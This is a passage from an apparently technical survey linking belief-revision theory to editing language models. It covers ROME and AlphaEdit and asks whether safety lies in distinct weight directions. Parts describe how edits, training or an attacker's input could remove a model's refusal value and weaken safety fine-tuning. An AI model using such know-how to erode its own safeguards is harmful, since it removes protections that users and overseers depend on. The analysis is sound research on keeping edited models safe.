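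One could require revision to respect every splitting that appears under any choice of letters. Haldimann and Beierle (2022) propose a postulate of this kind in *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders*. In their example, an agent believes that exactly one of two programs on a computer has internet access. This belief does not split if the letters are "program 1 has access" and "program 2 has access", but it does if the second letter is replaced with "an odd firewall setting lets exactly one program through". An agent who learns that the firewall is normal can then revise only its belief about the firewall.

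Changing the letters can therefore reveal useful structure, but the general postulate is too strong. When the four-belief system learns ¬h, it must keep s if the letters are h and s, and d if the letters are h and d. But s and d together imply h, which contradicts ¬h, so no revision that satisfies Consistency can respect both splittings. Someone has to decide which descriptions matter, because the belief set does not contain that information.

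### Relevance between sentences

Aravanis (2023) objects instead that P constrains only belief sets that split. He proposes a notion of relevance between sentences that applies to any belief set and is more refined than P. Dalal's operator respects this notion to some extent.

In *Relevance in Belief Update*, Aravanis (2021) had already worked out the idea for updates, which deal with changes in the world. He requires that updating by φ leave the agent's beliefs unchanged on every sentence that shares no letters with φ. He proves that, for updates, this requirement is equivalent to weak P, even though it does not mention splitting. An update changes each world in [K] separately, and a single world always splits letter by letter.

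Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update need the relevance condition added. In one version of their story about the book and the magazine, a robot makes sure that the book is on the floor. Aravanis shows that the postulates still allow the agent to conclude that the magazine is on the table, even though moving the book doesn't affect the magazine. The postulates also allow r to be removed when a new bridge is built. The relevance condition rules out both results because the sentences involved share no propositional letters.

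The axiom does not help with s. Suppose the manufacturer changes the recipe and C becomes harmful. The letter s does not occur in ¬h, so a system that believed s must keep believing it. Researchers who study reasoning about action call the general difficulty the ramification problem. Actions have indirect effects, and a rule that keeps everything unmentioned the same does not account for them.

Aravanis's remedy is to add causal relationships, which state that one change brings about another under a given condition. For compound C, the developer would write that a change from harmless to harmful ends the permission. The requirement to stay the same would then apply only to letters that are not connected to the input by any chain of causal relationships. The system could give up s but would have to keep m and r. Causal relationships are separate from the ordinary sentences in the belief set,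 so closure under consequence cannot hide them.

### Belief bases

Another way to preserve the reason for s is to revise a belief base, the list of sentences that the agent holds in their own right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob have the same belief set, which includes the beliefs that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe's base contains these as two separate beliefs. Bob's base contains the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, while Bob concludes that she will not.

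Give the four-belief system the base {m, h, h → s, r}. It still believes s, but only as a consequence of other beliefs. To learn ¬h, it removes h from the base and adds ¬h, which leaves

{m, ¬h, h → s, r}.

The system keeps m and r and believes neither s nor ¬s, as the table requires. When it learns ¬m, it replaces only m. This takes four sentences and no ranks. A ranking of the whole belief set can produce the same behaviour, just as Abe and Bob could share a belief set but prefer to keep different parts of it. However, the base makes the reason for s explicit.

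Base contraction does not have to satisfy Recovery either. Suppose someone believes that a coin was tossed and that it landed heads. If they give up the belief that it was tossed, they must also give up the belief that it landed heads. If they later believe again that it was tossed, Recovery would require them to believe again that it landed heads, but base contraction does not.

A base does not always determine which belief to give up. If the developer tells the system ¬s, it has to give up h or h → s, and the base does not rank them. The developer wants the system to keep the chemistry, h, and drop the bridge, h → s, so the system also needs a preference between them. The result also depends on which beliefs the developer writes down. If the base lists s separately alongside h and h → s, the permission survives when the system learns that C is harmful, because it does not depend only on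 h and h → s.

Delgrande and Peppas describe a related structure from Samir Chopra and Parikh, in which an agent has several local theories whose vocabularies may overlap. In one version, the agent merges the theories that share a letter with the new information, revises the merged theory and leaves the rest alone. The four-belief system could have one theory about h and s, one about m and one about r, so that news about C would never affect r.

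### Declaring what is irrelevant

Delgrande and Peppas themselves leave K as it is and add explicit declarations of irrelevance. A declaration σ →→ Y means that, when the agent believes σ, the letters in Y are independent of all the others. If an input φ uses only letters in Y and contradicts K, the revision must then satisfy

K\*φ = (K\*φ restricted to Y) + (K restricted to the other letters).

Condition σ allows independence to depend on context. In an example adapted from Judea Pearl, John and Mary both live within earshot of a fire alarm and will phone if it goes off. If it doesn't go off, whether John phones is independent of whether Mary does.

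They prove that weak P is equivalent to making an unconditional declaration for every part of the finest splitting and every combination of parts. P fails in the four-belief system because it includes a declaration that h is independent of everything else. A developer can replace that declaration with one that {h, s} is independent of m and r. The system must then keep m and r when it learns ¬h, which reduces the 255 possible results to three: it believes s, believes ¬s, or has no opinion on s. One of these is the desired result, and the relative ranks of h∨s and s→h determine which one the system adopts.

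To protect r more broadly, the developer can declare that {m, h, s} is independent of r. No consistent input about the mayor, the compound or the permission can then remove r, even if it contradicts several beliefs at once. This protection does not depend on the rank of r, and unlike immunity, it leaves r open to correction. If the developer decides that r was a mistake and supplies ¬r, Success still requires the system to accept it. The system must also accept ¬r from an attacker, so the developer still needs to control who may change the system's values.

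Declarations can come from knowledge of the subject, a causal theory, or a Bayesian network (a diagram of direct dependencies between variables). The form of a belief base can also suggest them. Listing a and b separately is some evidence that they are unrelated, while the single entry a∧b may record one indivisible item. Dalal, however, wanted revision to ignore this difference.

Delgrande and Peppas ask for declarations of irrelevance rather than relevance because omissions do less harm that way. A missing link makes a Bayesian network treat two connected things as independent, whereas a missing declaration only gives the revision less guidance. How an omission affects safety depends on which sentence the declaration covers. Omitting the declaration for h allows the system to give up a dangerous permission, but omitting the one for r leaves r unprotected.

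The developer also has to decide what each subject includes. If information about someone's phone is independent of information about their car, the declaration has to cover the phone's colour, make and battery level. A declaration that protects r from factual news has to list every factual letter, including those for facts the system has not yet learned.

Declarations apply only when the input contradicts K. Delgrande and Peppas suppose that someone believes Daphne has a Honda or an iPhone, without knowing which. They think that learning she has a different car should not affect beliefs about her phone. P cannot ensure this because the belief does not split into one about cars and one about phones. But learning only that she has no Honda contradicts nothing, so Vacuity makes the agent conclude that she has an iPhone, even if cars and phones have been declared unrelated. A system that believed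 "either someone forged C's safety tests or I may give out the instructions" would likewise acquire the permission on learning that the tests were genuine.

The declaration that protects r also does not apply to mixed inputs, which use letters from both of its sides. An example is m→¬r, "if A is the mayor, the system need not refuse such requests". Whether the system gives up r or its belief about the mayor again depends on their ranks.

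## Relevance under repeated updates

Axiom P and the AGM postulates each describe a single revision, but developers update the same model many times. An update that A is no longer the mayor must give the four-belief system a new belief set and a new plausibility ranking of worlds, because the ranking determines which beliefs the next update removes. The AGM postulates determine only the top of the new ranking, which must consist of the worlds in [K\*φ].

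If ψ is compatible with K\*φ, the AGM postulates require a further revision by ψ to produce K\*(φ∧ψ). If ψ contradicts K\*φ, they don't connect the result to what the agent believed before it learned φ.

### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl showed that this freedom permits odd results. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020) retell their example in *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision*. Someone meets a woman who sounds smart and looks rich, and believes that she is both. They would still think she was rich if she turned out not to be smart. They then get evidence that she is not smart, but later learn that she is. Although none of this concerns her money, the AGM postulates allow them to end up with no opinion on whether she is rich, because after the first revision they may consider "smart and poor" as plausible as "smart and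 rich".

Darwiche and Pearl's remedy is to revise belief states instead of belief sets. A belief state E includes a belief set, B(E), and a plausibility ranking, so two agents with the same beliefs but different rankings can respond differently to the same news. In the table, the agent learns ψ and then φ.

| Postulate | Condition on beliefs | Equivalent condition on the ranking when the agent learns ψ |
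|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If φ implies ψ, then B(E\*ψ\*φ) = B(E\*φ) | Worlds where ψ is true keep their order among themselves. |
| DP2 | If φ implies ¬ψ, then B(E\*ψ\*φ) = B(E\*φ) | Worlds where ψ is false keep their order among themselves. |
| DP3 | If ψ ∈ B(E\*φ), then ψ ∈ B(E\*ψ\*φ) | A ψ-world that ranked above a ¬ψ-world stays above it. |
| DP4 | If ¬ψ ∉ B(E\*φ), then ¬ψ ∉ B(E\*ψ\*φ) | A ψ-world that ranked at least as high as a ¬ψ-world still does. |

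Because "she is smart" contradicts "she is not smart", DP2 requires the person to end up with the beliefs they would have had without the mistaken evidence, including that she is rich.

Axiom P gives the same answer for a different reason. Her intelligence and her wealth belong to separate parts of the belief set, so neither piece of news changes the belief about her wealth. Aravanis and colleagues conclude that this example, like several others in the literature on repeated revision, was really about relevance. In their view, the DP postulates "try to do more than what they should".

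### Two facts in one notice

Suppose an agent has two unrelated beliefs, so that K = Cn(a, b). In the four-belief system, a could be the belief that the agent may give out instructions for compound C, and b the belief that A is the mayor. The developer sends a notice, ¬a∧b, which withdraws the permission and mentions that A is the mayor. Later A loses an election, and the agent learns ¬b.

After the notice, the agent believes ¬a and b, which belong to separate parts. The election concerns only b, so P requires the agent to keep ¬a, and the permission stays withdrawn.

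DP2 leads to the opposite result. Since ¬b contradicts ¬a∧b, the agent must end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had learned only ¬b, starting from K. P itself requires the agent to keep a in that case. So a returns, and the system may give out the instructions again because a mayor lost an election.

DP2 and P conflict over how to order two worlds. The notice is false in both the world with a and ¬b and the world with ¬a and ¬b, so DP2 requires them to keep their order. P makes their order depend on what the agent believes now, so the world with a must rank above the other before the notice and below it afterwards.

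Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki, in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision*, first proved that P is inconsistent with each of the four DP postulates, using one belief set in a language of three letters. Aravanis and colleagues generalised this in two theorems, which assume a finite language, the AGM postulates restated for belief states, and only the weak version of P.

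- Take any belief set that splits into parts, with a substantive belief in at least two of them. It has at least one plausibility ranking for which P conflicts with each of DP1 to DP4. For each postulate there is an input such that no revision can satisfy that postulate and also satisfy P before and after the input.
- With DP2, the conflict arises for every ranking of such a belief set. It also arises for every ranking of a belief set that contains some substantive belief but none about at least two of the letters.

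The four-belief system splits into four parts, so no method of revising it can satisfy both P and DP2 for all inputs. Dalal's rule satisfies P, so it violates the DP postulates. The theorems do not imply that every input produces a conflict, and an agent might go a long time without receiving one that does.

P gives the better answer about the notice, because an election is no evidence about the permission, and a developer who had withdrawn it would not want it restored. DP2 is more reasonable if the later news discredits the notice, for example if the system learns that A had already left office when the notice was written. A notice with one mistake may contain others, or may be a forgery, so returning to a is then at least defensible. The sentences ¬a∧b and ¬b do not distinguish the election from the mistaken notice.

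### Weakening DP2

Critics of DP2 use an example with the same structure from Konieczny and Pino Pérez. An engineer knows nothing about the condition of a circuit's adder and multiplier. She comes to believe that both work, then learns that the multiplier does not. If she accepted "both work" as one sentence, DP2 makes her lose her belief that the adder works.

Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, discuss two replies. Samir Chopra and colleagues replace DP2 with

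B(E\*¬ψ\*ψ) = B(E\*ψ),

which cancels an input only if the next one is its exact negation. The election result is not the exact negation of the developer's notice, so the permission can stay withdrawn.

This solves the example but not the conflict with P. Suppose an agent again starts out believing a and b, learns that both are false, and then learns that at least one is true (a∨b). The replacement requires it to believe both again. By Subexpansion, it must then also conclude b if it learns a instead of a∨b. But P requires an agent that believes ¬a and ¬b to keep ¬b when it learns a.

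James Delgrande and Yi Jin keep DP2 but argue that the engineer learned a set of two sentences, one about each component, rather than a conjunction. Her beliefs are the same either way, but her later revisions can differ, because refuting one member of a set need not cancel the other. Chandler and Booth propose a version of DP2 for sets that applies only when the later input refutes every member.

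They reject Delgrande and Jin's stronger rule that the unrefuted member must always survive. If the engineer is convinced that a friend has made sure the adder works only when the multiplier does, she should give up both beliefs. The same difficulty arose for P with the permission that depended on C being harmless.

### How much of the ranking to change

A developer might therefore send the two facts separately, first ¬a and later ¬b. Whether this works depends on how much of the ranking each revision changes. Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, compare policies that all satisfy the DP postulates:

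- Natural revision moves the most plausible worlds where the input is true to the top and leaves the others in their old order. It changes the ranking as little as the DP postulates allow.
- Lexicographic revision moves every world where the input is true above every world where it is false, and keeps the old order within each group. It changes the ranking the most.
- Restrained revision works like natural revision but also breaks ties in favour of the input.

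When the agent learns ¬a, natural revision promotes only the world with ¬a and b. The two worlds without b keep their old order, with the a-world ranked higher, so when A loses the election, the permission returns even though the developer withdrew it in a separate message. Restrained revision gives the same result, because there was no tie to break. Under lexicographic revision, both worlds with ¬a rise above both worlds with a, and the permission stays withdrawn. In this sequence, lexicographic revision satisfies both P and the DP postulates.

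Darwiche and Pearl had a similar complaint about natural revision. An observer thinks a strange animal is a bird, then sees that it is red. When an expert later says that it is not a bird, natural revision makes the observer stop believing that it is red. Restrained revision avoids this error because the observer had no prior opinion about the colour, and restrained revision breaks such ties in favour of the new evidence.

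Lexicographic revision has a different fault: it ranks newer information above everything older. In Booth and Meyer's example, someone clearly sees a red creature in the distance. A local tells them that if it is red, it is a bird. It comes closer and is plainly not a bird. Lexicographic revision makes them give up their belief that the creature is red in order to keep the local's claim.

The same thing can happen to the rule against helping to hurt people. When the four-belief system learned m→¬r ("if A is the mayor, the system need not refuse such requests"), it kept r and gave up m. Suppose it now learns that A is the mayor after all. Lexicographic revision ranked every world where m→¬r is true above every world where it is false, so the system accepts m and gives up r. Natural and restrained revision keep r, because worlds with m and r still rank above those with m and ¬r. These two conservative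 policies are therefore better at protecting an old value, but they also protect an old permission that the developer has tried to withdraw.

### Requiring the ranking to split

Another response keeps the idea of separate subjects but applies it to the ranking. Kern-Isberner and Brewka, in *Strong Syntax Splitting for Iterated Belief Revision*, give each world a number, with 0 for the most plausible. A ranking κ splits if the number for a whole world is the sum of numbers for its parts:

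κ(ω) = κ₁(ω₁) + κ₂(ω₂).

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the parts of world ω that concern the first and second subjects. If the input is a set containing one sentence about each part, their axiom requires the agent to revise each part separately and add the results. The new ranking then splits too, so the agent can handle the next update the same way.

Kern-Isberner and Brewka prove that a family of methods called c-revisions satisfies this axiom. Given a single sentence as input, these methods also satisfy the DP postulates. A c-revision adds a penalty to each world for every input sentence that is false there, then shifts all the numbers so that the lowest is 0. With the smallest penalties that make the agent accept the notice, the two-letter case comes out as follows:

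| World | Before the notice | After the set {¬a, b} | After the single sentence ¬a∧b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ¬a, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a, ¬b | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ¬a, ¬b | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both versions of the notice lead to the same beliefs, ¬a and b. When the agent later learns ¬b, only the bottom two rows matter. If the notice arrived as a set, the agent still believes ¬a. If it arrived as a single sentence, the agent returns to believing a, as DP2 requires, and the ranking no longer splits. The conflict with P therefore remains for conjunctions, and the method avoids it only when someone has already divided the message into parts.

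Splitting the ranking also accounts for the hidden bridge belief, which P left out when it protected s. If a ranking makes the four-belief system give up s along with h, it does not split between h and s. It places s above ¬s when h is true but ranks them equally when h is false, and adding a number for h to a separate number for s cannot produce that pattern. The new axiom therefore does not protect s from news about h. It can still protect m and r, provided the ranking splits into {h, s}, {m} and {r}. The developer has to supply such a ranking, which takes more information than a list of beliefs.

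Kern-Isberner, Heyninck and Beierle later extended this approach in *Conditional Independence for Iterated Belief Revision*, which defines conditional independence for belief states and gives axioms for revising them repeatedly. Haldimann, Kern-Isberner and Beierle also extended it by studying splitting for contraction, the operation closest to unlearning.

### When small changes miss the truth

A method of revision should also eventually lead to true beliefs. Kelly (1999), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Reliability, and Inductive Amnesia*, found that some strict forms of minimal change prevent this, because agents that follow them can predict the future only if they cannot remember the past.

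In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019) imagine an agent that receives an endless series of true observations, which eventually covers everything observable about the actual world. The agent succeeds if it settles on the actual world after finitely many changes of mind. Given a suitable starting ranking, lexicographic revision succeeds on every problem that any method can solve. So does conditioning, which deletes every world where an observation is false. Natural revision, which they call minimal revision, fails on some of these problems.

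Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, explain the failure with three worlds. To apply their example to compound C, suppose it damages the liver only, the kidneys only, or both, and researchers publish findings of damage but never findings of no damage. If C damages only the liver, no finding will rule out "both", so the agent can reach the truth only if it ranks "liver only" above "both" from the start. For the same reason, it must also rank "kidneys only" above "both".

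Now suppose C damages both organs. Under natural revision, each finding about the liver moves "liver only" to the top, and each finding about the kidneys does the same for "kidneys only". The agent can switch between these two beliefs forever without reaching "both". After one finding of each kind, conditioning leaves only "both", and lexicographic revision puts "both" at the top.

Natural revision does work on some problems. Baccini and colleagues prove that it succeeds whenever a finite set of observations can conclusively identify each world, provided the agent starts by treating all worlds as equally plausible. It can also succeed when there are finitely many worlds and the agent can observe when something is false as well as when it is true. If researchers also published findings of no damage, an agent that started by treating the three possibilities as equally plausible would reach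 the right one.

Baltag and colleagues also allow finitely many mistaken observations, each corrected by a later one. Of the methods compared, only lexicographic revision can then still learn everything learnable. An agent that conditions on a false report may rule out the actual world as a possibility, and no later correction can restore it.

If a developer changes the ranking as little as possible, the system may never combine two true findings about a drug's side effects, however often it receives them. Careful wording can reduce this problem. An update that states "C damages the kidneys as well as the liver" puts "both" at the top even under natural revision. Lexicographic revision makes such care unnecessary for factual updates, but it would also let the system lose r after a remark about the mayor. This matters for neural networks too, since Aravanis uses lexicographic revision to model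 how a simple kind of network learns.

If the ranking split by subject, the developer could let the factual parts change as much as learning requires and leave the part containing r unchanged. Inputs that mix the two subjects, such as m→¬r, would still be a problem.

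## What minimal change means for a network's weights

Belief revision starts from a belief set K, an operator that changes it, and a vocabulary of atomic sentences, while a developer starts from a network's weights and a procedure for adjusting them. Before any postulate can apply to a model update, someone has to decide what in the network corresponds to each of these components, and that choice affects what "minimal" means.

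### Doubts about beliefs in a language model

Hase and colleagues raise the possibility that a model only simulates the many people who wrote its training text. If so, it is hard to say what K would be, and an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" is unclear because it does not specify whose belief should change. But developers also train chat models on human ratings that favour true and consistent answers, and some philosophers think this is enough for a model to have beliefs. Nobody knows how much this training has that effect. If an edited answer does not carry over to a new context, the editing method may have failed, the model may be bad at staying consistent, or it may be imitating a different speaker.

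This uncertainty matters more for values than for facts. In the four-belief system, r was one sentence in one belief set. But a developer of a language model needs r to hold for every character the model might play, and testing its usual assistant character checks only one.

The revision operator is no easier to find. Hase and colleagues point out that nobody trained these models to revise beliefs. The pretraining text and the human ratings are fixed, so a model never has to take in a new fact during training and work out what else should change. A typical edit adjusts the weights slightly a few times until "Cowboy Carter" becomes the likely continuation of "Beyoncé's last studio album is". This trains the model further to predict text, and there is little reason to expect it to produce a rational revision. Hase and colleagues do mention one piece of contrary evidence, from experiments by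 Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and others. Models in further training sometimes relied more on data that had proved informative, which suggests that they may have learned some ability to weigh evidence.

Confidence is also ambiguous, because a model can express it in two ways. A model that is 80% sure about the album could give the words "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80%, or it could be certain to produce "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". If a developer raises the probability of the title to 95%, the model may still say that it is 80% sure. Neither number measures how entrenched the belief is. A developer could find that out only by making the belief conflict with another and seeing which one the model gives up.

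### Training a small network as repeated revision

Aravanis avoids these doubts by studying much simpler networks, in which every input is 0 or 1 and a threshold turns the output into 0 or 1 too. Each combination of inputs counts as a possible world, and [K] is the set of inputs to which the network answers 1. One of his networks has three inputs, a, b and c, and learns to answer 1 when at least two of them are 1. Its answers went through four stages during training:

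| Stage | Inputs (a, b, c) answered 0 | K is generated by | Correct answers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | logical truths only | 4 |
| 2 | 000 | a∨b∨c | 5 |
| 3 | 000, 001 | a∨b | 6 |
| 4 | 000, 001, 010, 100 | (a∧b)∨(a∧c)∨(b∧c) | 8 |

Aravanis proves that each step in such a sequence is a revision followed by a contraction:

Kᵢ₊₁ = (Kᵢ\*φ)÷ψ,

for some sentences φ and ψ that depend on the step. His earlier version of the theorem used trivial revision, which discards all old beliefs in a conflict. The newer one uses lexicographic revision and a matching form of contraction, so training can satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. It needs an extra condition, which amounts to saying that no input's answer changes during training and later changes back. Aravanis reports that training often meets this condition in practice, though nothing guarantees it. His other example, a network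 that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, met it and classified 29 of its 30 training images correctly.

The theorem is less informative than it sounds, because the proof constructs φ and ψ from the network's answers before and after each step. If the old and new [K] share some worlds, φ is true in exactly those worlds, and the contraction then adds the new ones. The version with trivial revision works for any two sets of answers, so it would also apply to a network that jumped to random answers. It redescribes a change that has already happened and cannot show that the change was rational or small. The newer version excludes some sequences, including sensible ones, such as a developer withdrawing the permission for compound C and later restoring it.

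In the handwriting network, K specifies which patterns of pixels count as a one, so it is closer to a definition than to a belief about who is mayor. The plausibility ranking also comes from the proof, not from the weights. Two networks with different weights can have the same K and give the same answers, yet respond differently to the next training example.

### How ROME inserts a fact

Research on model editing offers a more concrete candidate for a belief, a pair of vectors inside one layer. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP then processes each token separately. The first half of the MLP produces a list of activations, one per neuron, which we can think of as a key k. The second half looks up the value for that key by multiplying k by a weight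 matrix W, and adds the result, v = Wk, to the model's running representation of the token.

Meng and colleagues looked there because of an experiment. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt so that GPT-2 XL could no longer identify it, then restored one internal state at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The MLPs contributed most of this effect.

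Their editing method, ROME, therefore takes the new key k\* from the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random openings. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

The last step puts the pair into W. Let the columns of a matrix X be the keys the layer already uses, and the columns of Y their values. ROME looks for the new matrix Ŵ that

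minimises ‖ŴX − Y‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

In other words, it stores the new fact exactly while keeping the total squared error on the old ones as low as possible. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, give the derivation in full:

1. Assume that W was the best fit before the edit. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives WXXᵀ = YXᵀ.
2. With the constraint, the same calculation gives ŴXXᵀ = YXᵀ + λk\*ᵀ, where λ is an unknown vector.
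3. Write C for XXᵀ and subtract the first equation from the second. Then (Ŵ − W)C = λk\*ᵀ, so Ŵ = W + λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.
4. The constraint Ŵk\* = v\* determines λ, which gives

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

This is a precise version of the output reading of minimal change, restricted to a single layer. It has the same weakness, because minimizing the total error can produce a large error on one key, even one the model uses to refuse harmful requests.

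### How much of an edit reaches other keys

The formula also shows what happens to any other key k′. Its value changes by

Ŵk′ − Wk′ = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k′ / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) × (v\* − Wk\*).

The second factor is the change the developer wanted for k\*, and the first is the share of it that reaches k′. If the keys are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, C cancels out and the share is

(k\*·k′)/(k\*·k\*).

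Take k\* = (1, 0). The key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the edit, and the key (0, 1) receives none.

In this uncorrelated case, ROME's edit is also the smallest change to the weights that stores the new fact, measured by the sum of squares. The weight reading of minimal change therefore selects an edit that passes 60% of itself on to another key. A different edit leaves that key alone but has to change the weights more:

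| | Smallest change to the weights | Change that leaves (0.6, 0.8) alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share reaching (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Share reaching (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 0% |
| Share reaching (0, 1) | 0% | −75% |
| Relative size of the weight change | 1 | 1.25 |

So the smaller change is less local for one key and more local for the other. Limiting how far the weights can move, as Zhu and colleagues did, does not control which inputs an edit affects. De Cao and colleagues made this objection because networks are non-linear, but it applies even to a single linear layer.

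A share of 60% means that the layer's output moves 60% as far. The later layers determine whether the other answer changes.

Interference of this kind also cannot replace inference, because the other key receives part of the same change, whatever that key is about. If a developer edits a network to place the Space Needle in Paris, another Seattle building with a similar key will also shift part of the way towards Paris. In the four-belief system, a fraction of the change from "harmless" to "harmful" would not withdraw the permission s.

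Hu and colleagues measured these shares, with C included, for pairs drawn from 128 facts in eleven open models of up to 13 billion parameters. Most shares were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that were not. Larger models had less overlap, and within a model, later layers had more than earlier ones. A few pairs overlapped almost completely. In the first layer of GPT-J, the share between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00, so an edit there that made French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a share of 1.00. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning. Spelling may be a simpler explanation, since the names in each pair end in the same characters and little context has been processed by the first layer.

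They conclude that this overlap is the fundamental reason long sequences of edits fail, because each edit adds a disturbance to every overlapping fact. They expect the total disturbance to grow in proportion to the number of edits. But their measurements are also consistent with slower growth, since the shares average about zero and positive and negative ones would partly cancel.

### Protecting a list of keys

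Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace the trade-off between old and new facts with a constraint. Let X₀ contain the keys a developer wants to protect. An edit Δ leaves all their values unchanged if ΔX₀ = 0, because then

(W + Δ)X₀ = WX₀.

Edits with this property are said to lie in the null space of X₀. To find them, AlphaEdit looks for directions that the protected keys do not use. These are the eigenvectors of X₀X₀ᵀ with eigenvalue zero. If U is the matrix with these eigenvectors as its columns, then Q = UUᵀ is a projection that removes every other direction, and ΔQ satisfies the condition for any Δ. The method then chooses Δ to minimise

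‖(W + ΔQ)X₁ − Y₁‖² + ‖ΔQ‖² + ‖ΔQXₚ‖².

The first term stores the new facts, with keys X₁ and values Y₁. The second limits the size of the change, and the third protects the keys Xₚ of earlier edits. Q does not depend on the new facts, so a developer has to calculate it only once.

The protection is approximate. Fang and colleagues take X₀ from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, which gives far more keys than the layer has dimensions. These keys would normally use every direction to some extent and leave no exact null space, so the method treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, add that the guarantee covers only the sampled keys and depends on having found the right key for the subject. In their repeat of the method's tests, performance held through 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000.

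The two-number keys show how protecting too many keys can make an edit impossible. If a developer protects (0.6, 0.8), AlphaEdit would produce the edit in the right-hand column of the table if it had no penalty on the edit's size. If the developer also protects (0, 1), the two protected keys span the whole space, so no edit can change the layer's output for (1, 0). Makinson's screened revision can also block an input, but it does so because the input contradicts a core belief, whereas here a harmless fact about the mayor could be impossible to insert because its key is a mixture of protected ones.

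AlphaEdit's guarantee resembles axiom P, since both fix a region that the update must leave alone. P selects that region by subject matter, whereas AlphaEdit protects the inputs on its list, whatever they mean. Suppose each belief in the four-belief system has its own key, and the list contains the keys for m, s and r. When a developer edits h, all three beliefs stay, including s, the permission to give out instructions for a compound that is now harmful. P required the same wrong result. Taking s off the list does not ensure that the system gives it up, because the edit then changes s by an amount that depends on how much its key overlaps with the key for h. The method cannot distinguish a belief that should follow the edit from one that should stay, because the list does not record why the system holds either.

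A list of keys does protect more than its own entries, because an edit that leaves two keys unchanged also leaves every weighted sum of them unchanged. This could help with r. If the keys for harmful requests all lay within a subspace, a limited set of directions, a developer could use a sample of them to protect the whole subspace, including requests nobody has thought of yet. But any fact with a key in the same subspace would become impossible to edit. The approach works only if safety and knowledge mostly use different directions, which would be the geometric equivalent of a belief set that splits.

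### Whether safety has its own directions

Some methods for keeping models safe during further training, such as Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, rely on a subspace of this kind. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea on five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version to find the directions in which training had changed the weights most. They then trained the safety-trained models further, on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and compared the new weight changes with those directions.

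In one experiment, the researchers kept only the part of each new weight change that lay along the top safety directions. Compared with random directions that kept an equal amount of the change, these directions strengthened the effects of both harmful training and maths training. If they were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for harmful training. In another experiment, the training data were one-fifth harmful answers and the rest maths. Removing the safety directions from the resulting change made the model less harmful but also worse at maths, and removing random directions damaged its maths less.

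To test whether the real safety directions lay elsewhere, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of the weight changes from the original safety training, the harmful training and the maths training. The greatest overlap was between harmful training and maths. If safety training and the harmful training that undoes it acted on the same part of the network, those two should have overlapped most. When the researchers made their own safe versions by training the base models only on safe answers, the greatest overlap was between safety training and maths.

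Ponkshe and colleagues' last experiment is the most relevant to AlphaEdit because it examined activations instead of weights. The activations from two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently more similar to each other than to those from maths problems. The researchers conclude that safety is "highly entangled" with general learning.

This is strong evidence against defences that rely on the top directions of safety training. It is weaker evidence about factual updates, because learning to solve maths problems is a much broader change than learning who is mayor. The overlap comparisons also focus on the directions that account for most of a change or most of the activity, so they could miss a weak but decisive direction. Andy Arditi and others reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in language models. Both results could be right if one direction carries the decision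 to refuse, while the model recognises harmful requests using the same parts of the network as the rest of its knowledge. If so, a developer who protected only that direction would preserve the model's ability to refuse without protecting its ability to recognise when it should.

### Neurons as the vocabulary

Axiom P also requires the developer to choose atomic sentences, and its results depended on that choice. In a network, individual neurons are an obvious candidate. For several years most researchers thought neurons were unsuitable because of superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping directions. A single neuron would then respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Researchers trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the mixture.

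In 2026 several groups challenged this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

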